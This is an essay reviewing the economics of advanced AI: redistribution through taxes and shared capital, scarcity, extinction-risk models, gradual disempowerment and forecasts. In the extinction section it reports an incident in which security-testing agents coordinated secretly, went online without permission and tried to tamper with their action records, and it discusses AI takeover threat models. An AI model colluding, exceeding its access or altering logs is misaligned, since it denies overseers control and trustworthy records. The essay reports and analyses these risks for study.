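Many ordinary people also own some capital, and in the example a household needs only about 1 percent of the average holding to make up for its lost wages. The poorest half of Americans own 1 percent of household shares, or 2 percent of the average holding per household. If they owned the same proportion of all capital, they would receive an average of $19,000 a year, more than the $10,000 they lost. But 42 percent of Americans own no shares, so the people most at risk could receive much less than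 this average.

Philanthropy could also cover such a small sum, but it would be hard to ensure that the giving continues. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) imagine owners of robots who cooperate with one another only if each of them gives to everybody else. A shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

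Capital flight is a more serious objection to the tax itself. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. With returns of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country takes most of a decade to reach twice the capital of the other. With returns of 100 percent, it takes less than a year. Robot factories could also be built in more places, since they wouldn't need skilled local workers. Today a tax haven with few people stays a small economy, and larger countries can put pressure on it. An automated haven could outgrow the countries that tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel accept all this and hope, without much confidence, that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor one another and keep their promises.

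Owners can't move land and minerals abroad to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel reject a tax on natural resources as the main remedy because these resources earn only about 5 percent of income, too little for the tax to cap inequality. Yet 5 percent of output in the example is $50,000 a household. A tax that took a fifth of that would replace the lost income without driving factories abroad. If the aim is only to prevent losses, this is a better option than they suggest.

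Both the argument and the replies assume that owners keep what they own. Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in these debates often go unstated, and secure human property rights are one of them. If AI systems controlled the capital, people's shares would be worth no more than a promise of basic income.

### How the main instruments work

Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven possible policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026). They compare how well each policy protects people's welfare, how much agency and democratic power it leaves people, how long it would last in different scenarios, and how feasible it is. These criteria conflict because the policies that give people the most secure claim on output are often the hardest to introduce.

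| Instrument | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The state pays everyone the same amount of cash | Tax revenue every year, and payments that rise with capital income |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns shares and pays out the dividends or spends them on services | A large stake, and enough reinvestment to keep it large |
| Basic capital | Each person owns shares and lives partly on the dividends | A transfer of shares, and a ban on selling them |
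| Tax on compute or robots | Owners pay according to their hardware or what it earns | Cooperation between countries |
| Token tax | Buyers of AI services pay a surcharge on use | Reliable metering, and AI services that keep a large share of income |
| Windfall clause | AI companies promise in advance to give away much of any extraordinary profit | Companies that sign early and can't back out |

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper on 24 interventions, recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built on a negative income tax, under which people with low earnings receive money from the state. If the state guaranteed $20,000 and withdrew 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings would get $20,000 from the state, someone who earned $10,000 would get $15,000, and the payment would end at earnings of $40,000. This suits an uncertain future because it costs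 little if jobs survive and expands automatically if they don't. The researchers used an automated method to rate the interventions, so the ranking depends on the judgements built into that method. A negative income tax also doesn't settle where the money would come from once there are few wages left to tax.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models production as requiring both hardware, such as chips, robots and buildings, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. The elasticity of substitution between the two is below one. Once AI can do all the thinking, its owners can copy it onto whatever hardware exists, so thinking becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the bottleneck.

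Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and hardware and thinking each receive half of all income at first. If the supply of thinking grows ninefold while hardware stays the same, thinking's share falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. If it grows 99-fold, the share falls to 1 percent. A token tax of 20 percent on thinking done by AI would therefore raise 10 percent of output at the start, then 2 percent, then 0.2 percent. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run but would eventually become irrelevant. Lasting reductions would have to come from the ownership of hardware or from taxes on its earnings.

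This conclusion depends on AI companies competing. If one company had the only system worth using, it could keep its price high, and software would continue to earn a large share of income. The essay *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* suggests that AI could also become a cheap commodity, with the profits going to whoever holds proprietary data. Since nobody knows which part of the industry will earn the money, a tax on profits or on capital in general is safer than a tax on one input.

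Token taxes could raise revenue for countries without AI companies of their own. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes collecting the surcharge at the point of sale, so a government gets revenue where people use AI rather than where the servers are. This would be harder to avoid than a tax on compute, because a company can move its data centres abroad but most of its customers will stay where they are.

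A basic income paid from any of these taxes needs a rule for raising it. If average income grew 20 percent a year, a fixed payment that started at a quarter of average income would fall to 4 percent of it after ten years. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour tying the payment to capital income. They also note that giving everyone the same amount doesn't reduce the dollar gap between rich and poor, so the effect on inequality depends on who pays. That is true of the measure they use, but that measure is a weak guide to poverty. Giving $100,000 each to a household with an income of $50,000 and one with $5 million leaves the gap between them unchanged but triples the first household's income.

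Basic capital grows automatically with the economy and gives people a claim that doesn't depend on next year's budget. Trammell and Ho think the main difference between these schemes is how much control people get over capital. With a basic income, voters can influence companies only through the law. A public fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends wherever the company moves. With basic capital, citizens hold the votes and dividends themselves. Trammell and Ho even consider giving each citizen a switch that can turn off a particular piece of equipment, much as workers today can strike. They offer this mainly to show how far control could go, and admit it would be very dangerous if done badly.

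The case for such control is that people whose labour is no longer valuable may also lose political influence. Trammell and Ho counter that nearly all developed countries already make large payments to the elderly and the disabled, whose labour employers don't value much. A basic income could last in the same way, though the societies that make those payments today still need most people's work.

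If a public fund owned only 10 percent of all capital in the example and paid out everything it earned, each household would receive $95,000, and a household with the average wage would have 2.4 times its old income. But a fund that pays out everything doesn't grow. Even if it reinvested half its income, it would grow 10 percent a year while private owners' capital grew 16 percent, and its share of all capital would halve every 13 years. To keep its share constant, it would have to save as large a share of its income as the rich do. Governments under pressure to raise payments might find that difficult.

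Starting early would help. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, describes a dilemma in taxing capital. A well-known theorem puts the best tax on capital at zero before anyone has saved anything, but once people have made all their saving choices, a tax can no longer change them. Real governments are always somewhere in between. A one-off transfer of shares in AI companies wouldn't undo past investment, but investors would reasonably expect another transfer later. Growiec and colleagues report that basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, rather than on where its capital is, is one way to make the transfer harder to escape.

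Taxing consumption avoids much of this trouble. It doesn't discourage saving if people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore expect consumption taxes to become a main source of revenue as AI displaces labour. A flat consumption tax could fund a generous income for everyone, but as Trammell and Patel note, it wouldn't stop capital from becoming ever more concentrated. Korinek and Lockwood also foresee a later stage in which autonomous AGI systems absorb a growing share of resources, and taxing what people consume no longer raises enough revenue. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting a fishery, where taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people discount the future. In a simple case, the best yearly tax rate on AGI's capital equals the discount rate, commonly put at about 4 percent.

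### Sharing between countries

A country can tax only what its people own or buy. If its households owned a twentieth as much capital as the average household in the example, a 1.1 percent tax on capital income would raise $500 per household instead of $10,000.

Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. Full automation would remove that advantage, and Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital. Oil or minerals would help only a few, partly because foreigners own some of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

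The proposals for sharing AI's benefits across borders are weak compared with the problem. Jang lists several in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, including pooled compute, wider access to advanced systems and the windfall clause, under which a company promises to share any extraordinary profits. The clause is attractive because signing it costs a company little today, but a company that did make such profits would gain a great deal by getting out of it. Access to AI is easier to share than money, but if hardware is the bottleneck, free software would be worth little to a country without chips.

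### What superintelligence could not make plentiful

Even a fair distribution of output wouldn't give everyone everything they wanted. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) lists what AGI might leave scarce: energy, land, minerals, compute, the capacity of ecosystems, trusted institutions, human attention, care, legitimacy and positional goods.

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976 without defining it clearly. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reconstructs the definition as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some are physically scarce, such as old master paintings and unspoiled landscapes. Others are scarce for social reasons. A status symbol loses its value when everybody has one, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once tourists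 arrive.

Growth doesn't end the competition for these goods. If a hundred houses stand on a beautiful bay and everyone's income rises tenfold, the same hundred families can outbid everyone else, at perhaps ten times the price. Uneven growth changes who can afford such goods. If a 7.4 percent tax doubles the example household's income to $120,000, that income still falls from 60 percent of the average to 12 percent. The household can buy far more bread and clothing than before, but it may lose its flat in the city centre to a richer bidder.

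Cheaper goods can make land more expensive. Suppose families have $60,000 each and spend $40,000 on goods and $20,000 on rent. If the same goods cost only $4,000, each family has $36,000 more to bid for the same homes. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), such rents rise only if people have resources left after buying more of whatever has become cheap. If they spend the whole saving on better food and more travel, landlords gain nothing. The condition is sensible, but the paper's numbers come only from simulations, so they don't show how real families would divide the money.

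Hirsch also thought that much of the effort in these contests is wasted. When more people compete for the same number of leadership jobs, they all spend longer in education to get the same jobs. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch stretched the idea too far, because Harvard has limited places but education as such can expand. On Tyssedal's reading, the job is the positional good and education is only a means of winning it. There would still be only one head of government even though superintelligence could give everyone an excellent tutor.

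Status can be just as strictly limited. *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014) recounts that the soprano Maria Callas demanded one dollar more than an opera house's second-highest-paid singer, which only one singer can have. The total supply of attention could grow, because people who no longer had to work could spend many more hours with their children, friends and patients. But for one performer to have a million listeners for an hour, a million people have to spend that hour listening rather than performing.

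In a later paper, *The Mirage of Abundance*, Tyssedal uses Hirsch's idea against the promise of abundance. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, AI can't end scarcity, so it can't be expected to bring social harmony that way. As long as people's interests conflict, some will have a reason to misuse powerful AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the opposite hope, that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict.

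Tyssedal is right that AI would not literally end scarcity, and political power is the clearest example of something that would stay scarce. When one group gains more say over a law, others have less, however much the economy produces. Cheap food would give people little reason to stop fighting over power, because those who do so are seldom short of food.

How much the other scarcities matter depends on substitutes. Tyssedal grants that a fixed supply matters little in practice if people can get something else about as good. A perfect copy of a Vermeer might satisfy most people who want to look at one, though not a collector who wants to own the original. Status also comes from many contests, and somebody who will never be rich can still be the best chess player in town. AI could supply new copies, places and games, which would reduce some of the demand for goods in fixed supply.

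A weaker promise is that everyone could meet their basic needs cheaply. Tyssedal's argument doesn't rule this out, because food, clothing, medicine, energy and simple housing belong mostly to what the economist Roy Harrod called "democratic wealth", the goods an economy can make available to all. Housing needs land, but not the best land. A plot of 100 square metres for each of eight billion people would cover about half a percent of the world's land surface, and the price of a median American house already buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Care is the hardest need to meet, since some patients will want a person rather than a machine, but a society with little other work to do would have more people free to provide it.

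An economy can produce enough for everyone and still leave some people without. In the online discussion *Post scarcity is bullshit*, one participant points out that companies can copy films and software without limit and still charge for them, and predicts that prisoners, the citizens of hostile states and other unpopular groups would have no legal access to abundance. Another replies that many of these groups would have starved a century ago, so the benefits of growth have spread. Both have a point. World output is already around $12,500 a person, which would give everyone a modest living if shared equally, yet hundreds of millions remain very poor. If output rose tenfold, giving everyone $12,500 would take a tenth of it instead of all of it.

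## How extinction and loss of control enter the economics

Shares in robot companies and taxes on capital help people only if they survive and governments still have reason to serve them. Most growth models assume both. In a smaller body of work, economists drop these assumptions and ask how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth, and what makes an economy serve people.

### Routes to catastrophe

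The best-known danger is a takeover by AI with the wrong aims. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a powerful system could leave people without enough to live on by using energy for some other purpose, even if it isn't hostile. The Hugging Face break-in was a very mild example of lost control. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work separately on security tests, but the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

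People could also use an obedient AI to do harm. In talk slides from 2026, Charles Jones imagines someone designing a virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. He suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them.

A race between countries could end in war before anyone built a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think two rivals could each expect to win, because governments can't count an AI's abilities the way they count missiles. A government might also attack early because it feared that its rival's AI would soon find its submarines and make its nuclear deterrent useless. The political scientist James Fearon believes that countermeasures would protect the deterrent, but a frightened government might attack before it knew whether they worked.

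### How an economy could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth route that requires neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor any plan by the machines. It starts with why economies serve people today. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers receive about 60 percent of income. Companies therefore mostly make what people want, and need people to make it. People influence this system deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also benefit from being needed, as peasants did when kings relied on them for harvests and soldiers.

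AI could remove that dependence in stages. Firms would replace workers first and then managers, because a company whose staff check every investment would lose business to one whose AI decides in seconds. People would stop learning skills that machines were about to have, so they would need the machines sooner.

Once wages shrink, people spend less, and companies rely on that spending to learn what people want. More of the economy would then supply other companies, governments and AI systems, which would bid against households for land and electricity.

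Similarly, a state that lives on taxes from wages needs a healthy and educated population, but it would have much less reason to listen to its citizens if it lived on taxes from AI profits instead. Chan and colleagues add that automating a state's key functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might try to protect incomes by taxing AI companies, but the companies could use part of their growing wealth to influence parties and public opinion.

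Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. As an example of the relative kind, if people's incomes grow 3 percent a year while the whole economy grows 20 percent, after 30 years they are 2.4 times as rich, but their share of output has fallen to 1 percent of what it was.

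The first outcome doesn't automatically lead to the second, since 1 percent of an enormous economy could still feed everyone. The second would probably also require a political failure in which nobody enforced people's property rights or paid them a basic income anymore.

### Whether owners and voters could stop it

The main objection is that people would still own the companies and write the laws. Shareholders could dismiss an AI manager, and voters could require human directors or reserve land for housing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked organised resistance and conflict. Jedlička expects some of the largest disruptions to come before the most advanced AI, because people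 react to what they think is about to happen.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may not manage to coordinate, because the pressures on companies, governments and culture reinforce one another. The means of resistance would also get weaker. A general strike, for example, works because employers have no other workers, so it would be less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Competition can also shift wealth toward owners who hand control to AI. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes. One lets AI make every decision and earns 20 percent a year, while the other insists on human approval and earns 15 percent. If both reinvest everything, the cautious investor's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 22 percent in 30 years. A law requiring both investors to keep human approval would prevent this, but the same competition could then arise between countries.

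Oil states are a partial test because their governments also get much of their revenue from sources other than wages. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Good institutions can apparently survive oil revenue if they exist before it arrives. But even Norway needs its people to work, so oil is an easier test of institutions than AI would be.

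Jedlička's objection is a strong argument against the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Resistance has the best chance early, while employers and governments still need people.

### Why harm could arrive before the benefits

Weak links slow down the benefits of AI, but Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may speed up the harm, because breaking a single link can do great damage.

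In the example of the five-step iPhone business, making the designers infinitely productive would raise output by only 10 percent. Halving the designers' work would lower output by 22 percent, and cutting it by 90 percent would lower output by 80 percent. An AI that is superhuman only at software could therefore add little to growth and still help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology lab.

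Defence often depends on slower steps than attack does. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. In purely digital fields such as computer security, attack and defence could accelerate together.

Weak links also give some protection. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a practical reason to keep them alive, and slow automation gives governments more years to prepare. Weak links protect better against an AI takeover than against an attack by terrorists, who don't need the economy to keep running afterwards.

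### Growth against survival

Suppose AI makes consumption grow 10 percent a year while it runs, but each year brings a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should let it run. After T years,

consumption = e^(gT) times today's level

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. Once people switch the AI off, the risk ends and consumption stays at its new level for ever.

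One more year adds g to consumption but puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ. People should therefore stop when

v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of an American's life at $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10.

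How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. For v to rise by 4, consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the optimal choice in the model carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

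Even under log utility, the gamble raises expected well-being only as much as a safe doubling of consumption, which ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would produce in 35 years. Stopping after 20 years would achieve nearly four-fifths of that gain and lower the chance of extinction to 18 percent.

Extra consumption may also lose its value faster than log utility implies. Economists express the speed as a number γ, which is 1 for log utility. At γ = 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. Well-being is 6 today and cannot rise above 7, however rich people become.

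| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | × 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | × 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | × 1.27 | 2% |

Most empirical estimates of γ are above 1, according to Growiec and Prettner, so the cautious rows are more believable than the first.

Jones calls his values for the yearly risk "completely made up", and his answer depends heavily on them. The tipping point is 1.7 percent a year; at 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, even under log utility. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 percent a year from one of 2 percent, particularly when survey answers double with a change of wording. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, lists experts' guesses at the total risk ranging from about 0 to about 100 percent.

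### Longer lives

Jones's second model calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept in return for AI, rather than assuming a risk. The table gives the results.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

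At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7 percent. People already have 6 of the 7 possible units of well-being, and ordinary growth would in time supply much of the seventh. When the future is discounted, immediate infinite wealth adds about half a unit, or one-fourteenth of the total.

Medicine changes the result because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a person might reasonably accept a considerable risk to gain another century.

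The comparison is too favourable to AI in one respect, because it assumes that without this AI the death rate stays at 1 percent forever. Medicine would presumably keep improving, helped by narrower systems such as those that predict how proteins fold. The 29 percent therefore applies to a choice between this AI now and no medical progress ever.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no medical gains, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more future lives are at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because people in the distant future would live longer too and the model counts the larger population as a benefit. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has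 little reason to accept the 91 percent figure.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person's risk of death is the same in both cases, but only the first could end human history. Jones grants that many people would want a lower limit on acceptable risk for that reason.

### From cornucopia to extinction

Jones's models contain one kind of disaster, which either happens or doesn't, while Growiec and Prettner separate the events that would lead to it. "Transformative AI", their term for AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p1. It takes over the important decisions with probability p2 and has the wrong aims with probability p3. If its aims are right at first, it may still fail to correct them as circumstances change, with probability p4. The last column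 of the table uses made-up values of 80 percent for p1, 50 percent for p2, and 20 percent each for p3 and p4.

| Outcome | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − p1 | 20% |
| Transformative AI, but people keep control | p1 × (1 − p2) | 40% |
| "Cornucopia": takeover by an AI that serves people well | p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × (1 − p4) | 26% |
| "Doom": extinction or permanent loss of control | p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4) | 14% |

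In the example, nearly half the risk of doom comes from systems that worked well at first. An AI might provide plenty of housing and food but neglect clean air, because nobody included it in the definition of consumption. The AI might also fail to notice the side effects of rapid growth, or stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy.

Growiec and Prettner compare a world where AI takes over and consumption grows 5 to 40 percent a year with one where people stay in charge and it grows 1.75 percent. They assume that human decisions would slow everything down, so very fast growth requires giving up control. This leaves out an attractive compromise, in which people make only the most important decisions and accept growth of, say, 10 percent.

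They find that with 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and γ = 2, humanity should build the technology only if the immediate risk of extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. If the risk keeps rising with consumption, they find that humanity should never build it at γ = 2.

The first of these results is far stricter than Jones's 4.9 percent, mainly because the two papers value life differently. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive. Their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that amount, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars with survival costing one dollar a year. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or some $2 billion. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's paper, the same equations allow a risk of about 8 percent. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion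 that people might be better off without the technology then holds for anyone who expects a risk above about 8 percent, but not for every risk above 1 in 100,000.

The choice of units matters much less under log utility, where the model's acceptable risk is 45 percent. Even then, people in its fast-growing economy would permanently give up 87.5 percent of their annual consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. That sacrifice seems quite reasonable because, when consumption grows 30 percent a year, it puts people about seven years behind.

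### What safety is worth

If companies will build advanced AI anyway, a more practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

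US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or somewhat over 5 percent of GDP per person.

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Jones's full model assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is still 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

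That recommendation doesn't fit the paper's parameter values. Ten years of such spending would cost about 1.6 years of income and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values a future life at about 120 years of income, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 years of income. The March 2025 draft appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. With both in years, the best amount to spend at these settings is zero. If the risk were 5 percent, the best amount would be about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different settings, in which the best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of cases. These results presumably have the same problem.

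A smaller programme is much easier to defend. In his talks, Jones suggests spending $100 billion a year, a third of a percent of GDP or about $300 per American. At $10 million a life, a year of this spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by 3 in 100,000. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars would reduce the risk, and it would be hard to hire enough qualified researchers quickly. But the required reduction is so small that a large increase in spending looks worthwhile even if the total risk is only 1 percent.

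None of this depends on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, see this as an advantage, because an argument based on all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which democratic governments can't ask for. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. In Jones's model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the recommended spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, although the error in units affects both figures.

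### Who takes the gamble

The models assume a single planner who weighs everyone's gains against everyone's risk, but in practice a few companies and governments decide. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk of death for 340 million Americans amounts to an expected loss of $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so it has too little reason to be careful. Growiec and Prettner add that the successful heads of AI companies probably like risk more than most people do. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

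Competition between developers raises the risk of extinction. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the risk of extinction is 2 percent. If only one rushes, its chance of winning rises to 80 percent, and the risk of extinction rises to 6 percent. If both rush, each again has a 50 percent chance of winning, but the risk of extinction is 10 percent.

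| | Other is careful | Other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 | 19 |
| Rushes | 75 | 45 |

The table shows one developer's expected winnings, counting only the prize. Each developer expects to win more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. Each ends up with 45 instead of 49, and everyone else faces five times the risk. With these numbers, a developer would be careful only if it valued its own survival at more than about 6.5 times the prize. Governments that understand the danger might well value survival that highly, which would turn the race into a problem of trust. But a government that thought the danger was exaggerated would still rush. An agreement could help by making rushing easier to detect and less rewarding.

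The gains and the risk also fall on different people. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American, 13 to someone who consumes twice as much, and 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. The poor would therefore accept more risk for the same growth. But that growth may not reach them, so their willingness to accept risk doesn't mean that companies take it on their behalf. A household that loses its wages and owns no capital faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else and becomes poorer even if extinction is avoided.

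### What waiting costs

Delay makes sense when a mistake would be permanent and waiting would reveal more about the risk. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large potential benefits and damage if the damage is hard to reverse. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 each year but has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage of 50 that nobody can undo. If a year of trials in low-risk uses would reveal whether it causes that damage, waiting would give up a benefit of 1 and avoid an expected loss of 5. If people could instead repair the damage for 2, waiting would avoid an expected loss of only 0.2, and it would be better to go ahead and stop if something went wrong.

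This argument supports gradual adoption only if the trials are informative. A pause in which nobody learned anything would have a cost and no benefit. Trials of weaker systems might miss problems that appear only in systems strong enough to escape control.

*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the original code and, using new code, found that a pause is best under some settings.

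If AI would save lives, delaying it also means more people die. In Jones's example, halving the death rate would prevent about 40 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. For people alive today, a year's delay is therefore about as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk of extinction.

In the same model, with γ = 2, infinite consumption and a halved death rate, delaying a safe launch by ten years reduces its value by about 6 percent, or by about 2 percent if AI brings no medical gains. If launching today carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, the delay would be worthwhile in the case with medical gains if it brought the risk below about 4.5 percent. That is a demanding but not absurd target for ten years of safety research. If the risk today were only 2 percent, no amount of safety research could justify waiting ten years in that case.

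Delay could increase the total danger if the world is already in a risky period. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that humanity may have the technology to destroy itself but not yet the wealth to spend enough on safety. Faster growth could shorten this "time of perils". If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent over 30 years and 14 percent over 15 years.

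The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same when growth speeds up. If each new generation of AI brings its own risk, going through the generations twice as fast doubles the yearly risk and leaves the total unchanged. If safety research also takes a fixed number of years, faster growth raises the total risk. Growiec and Prettner think the background risks that AI might remove are small compared with those it would add. If natural disasters were the only threat, humanity could expect to survive for at least several hundred thousand years, and nuclear and biological weapons reduce that by perhaps a factor of 10 to 100. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves thousands of years, so delaying AI by ten years would add little risk from those sources.

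## What forecasters, bond prices and current data indicate

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is, which the models take as given. Researchers can ask informed people what they expect, or infer expectations from the prices of assets that would gain or lose value from fast growth or extinction.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 560 people about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They took eight hours on average to answer.

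Everyone first gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows the median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

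| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expected growth of 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probability of each scenario gives their overall forecast of 2.5 percent. If they had expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same calculation would give 6.2 percent. So their forecast is low mainly because they expect little extra growth even from very capable AI, and less because they doubt that such AI will arrive.

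In the rapid scenario, forecasters expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI accounting for about 10 million of the lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned how long electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, adds that the respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

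The researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited as well known, although the summary calls the participants "leading economists". The survey also prominently displayed historical data, so some participants may have started from past growth rates and adjusted too little.

### How close the rapid scenario comes to superintelligence

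The rapid scenario is roughly AGI with good robots. AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Much of this requires only the ability of a very good human, but in research AI compresses years of work into months or even days. The scenario therefore overlaps with superintelligence but doesn't require it.

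The "rapid" scenario also has no upper limit because it is the top category. Economists forecasting growth under it could be imagining anything from AI that barely fits the description to AI far beyond it.

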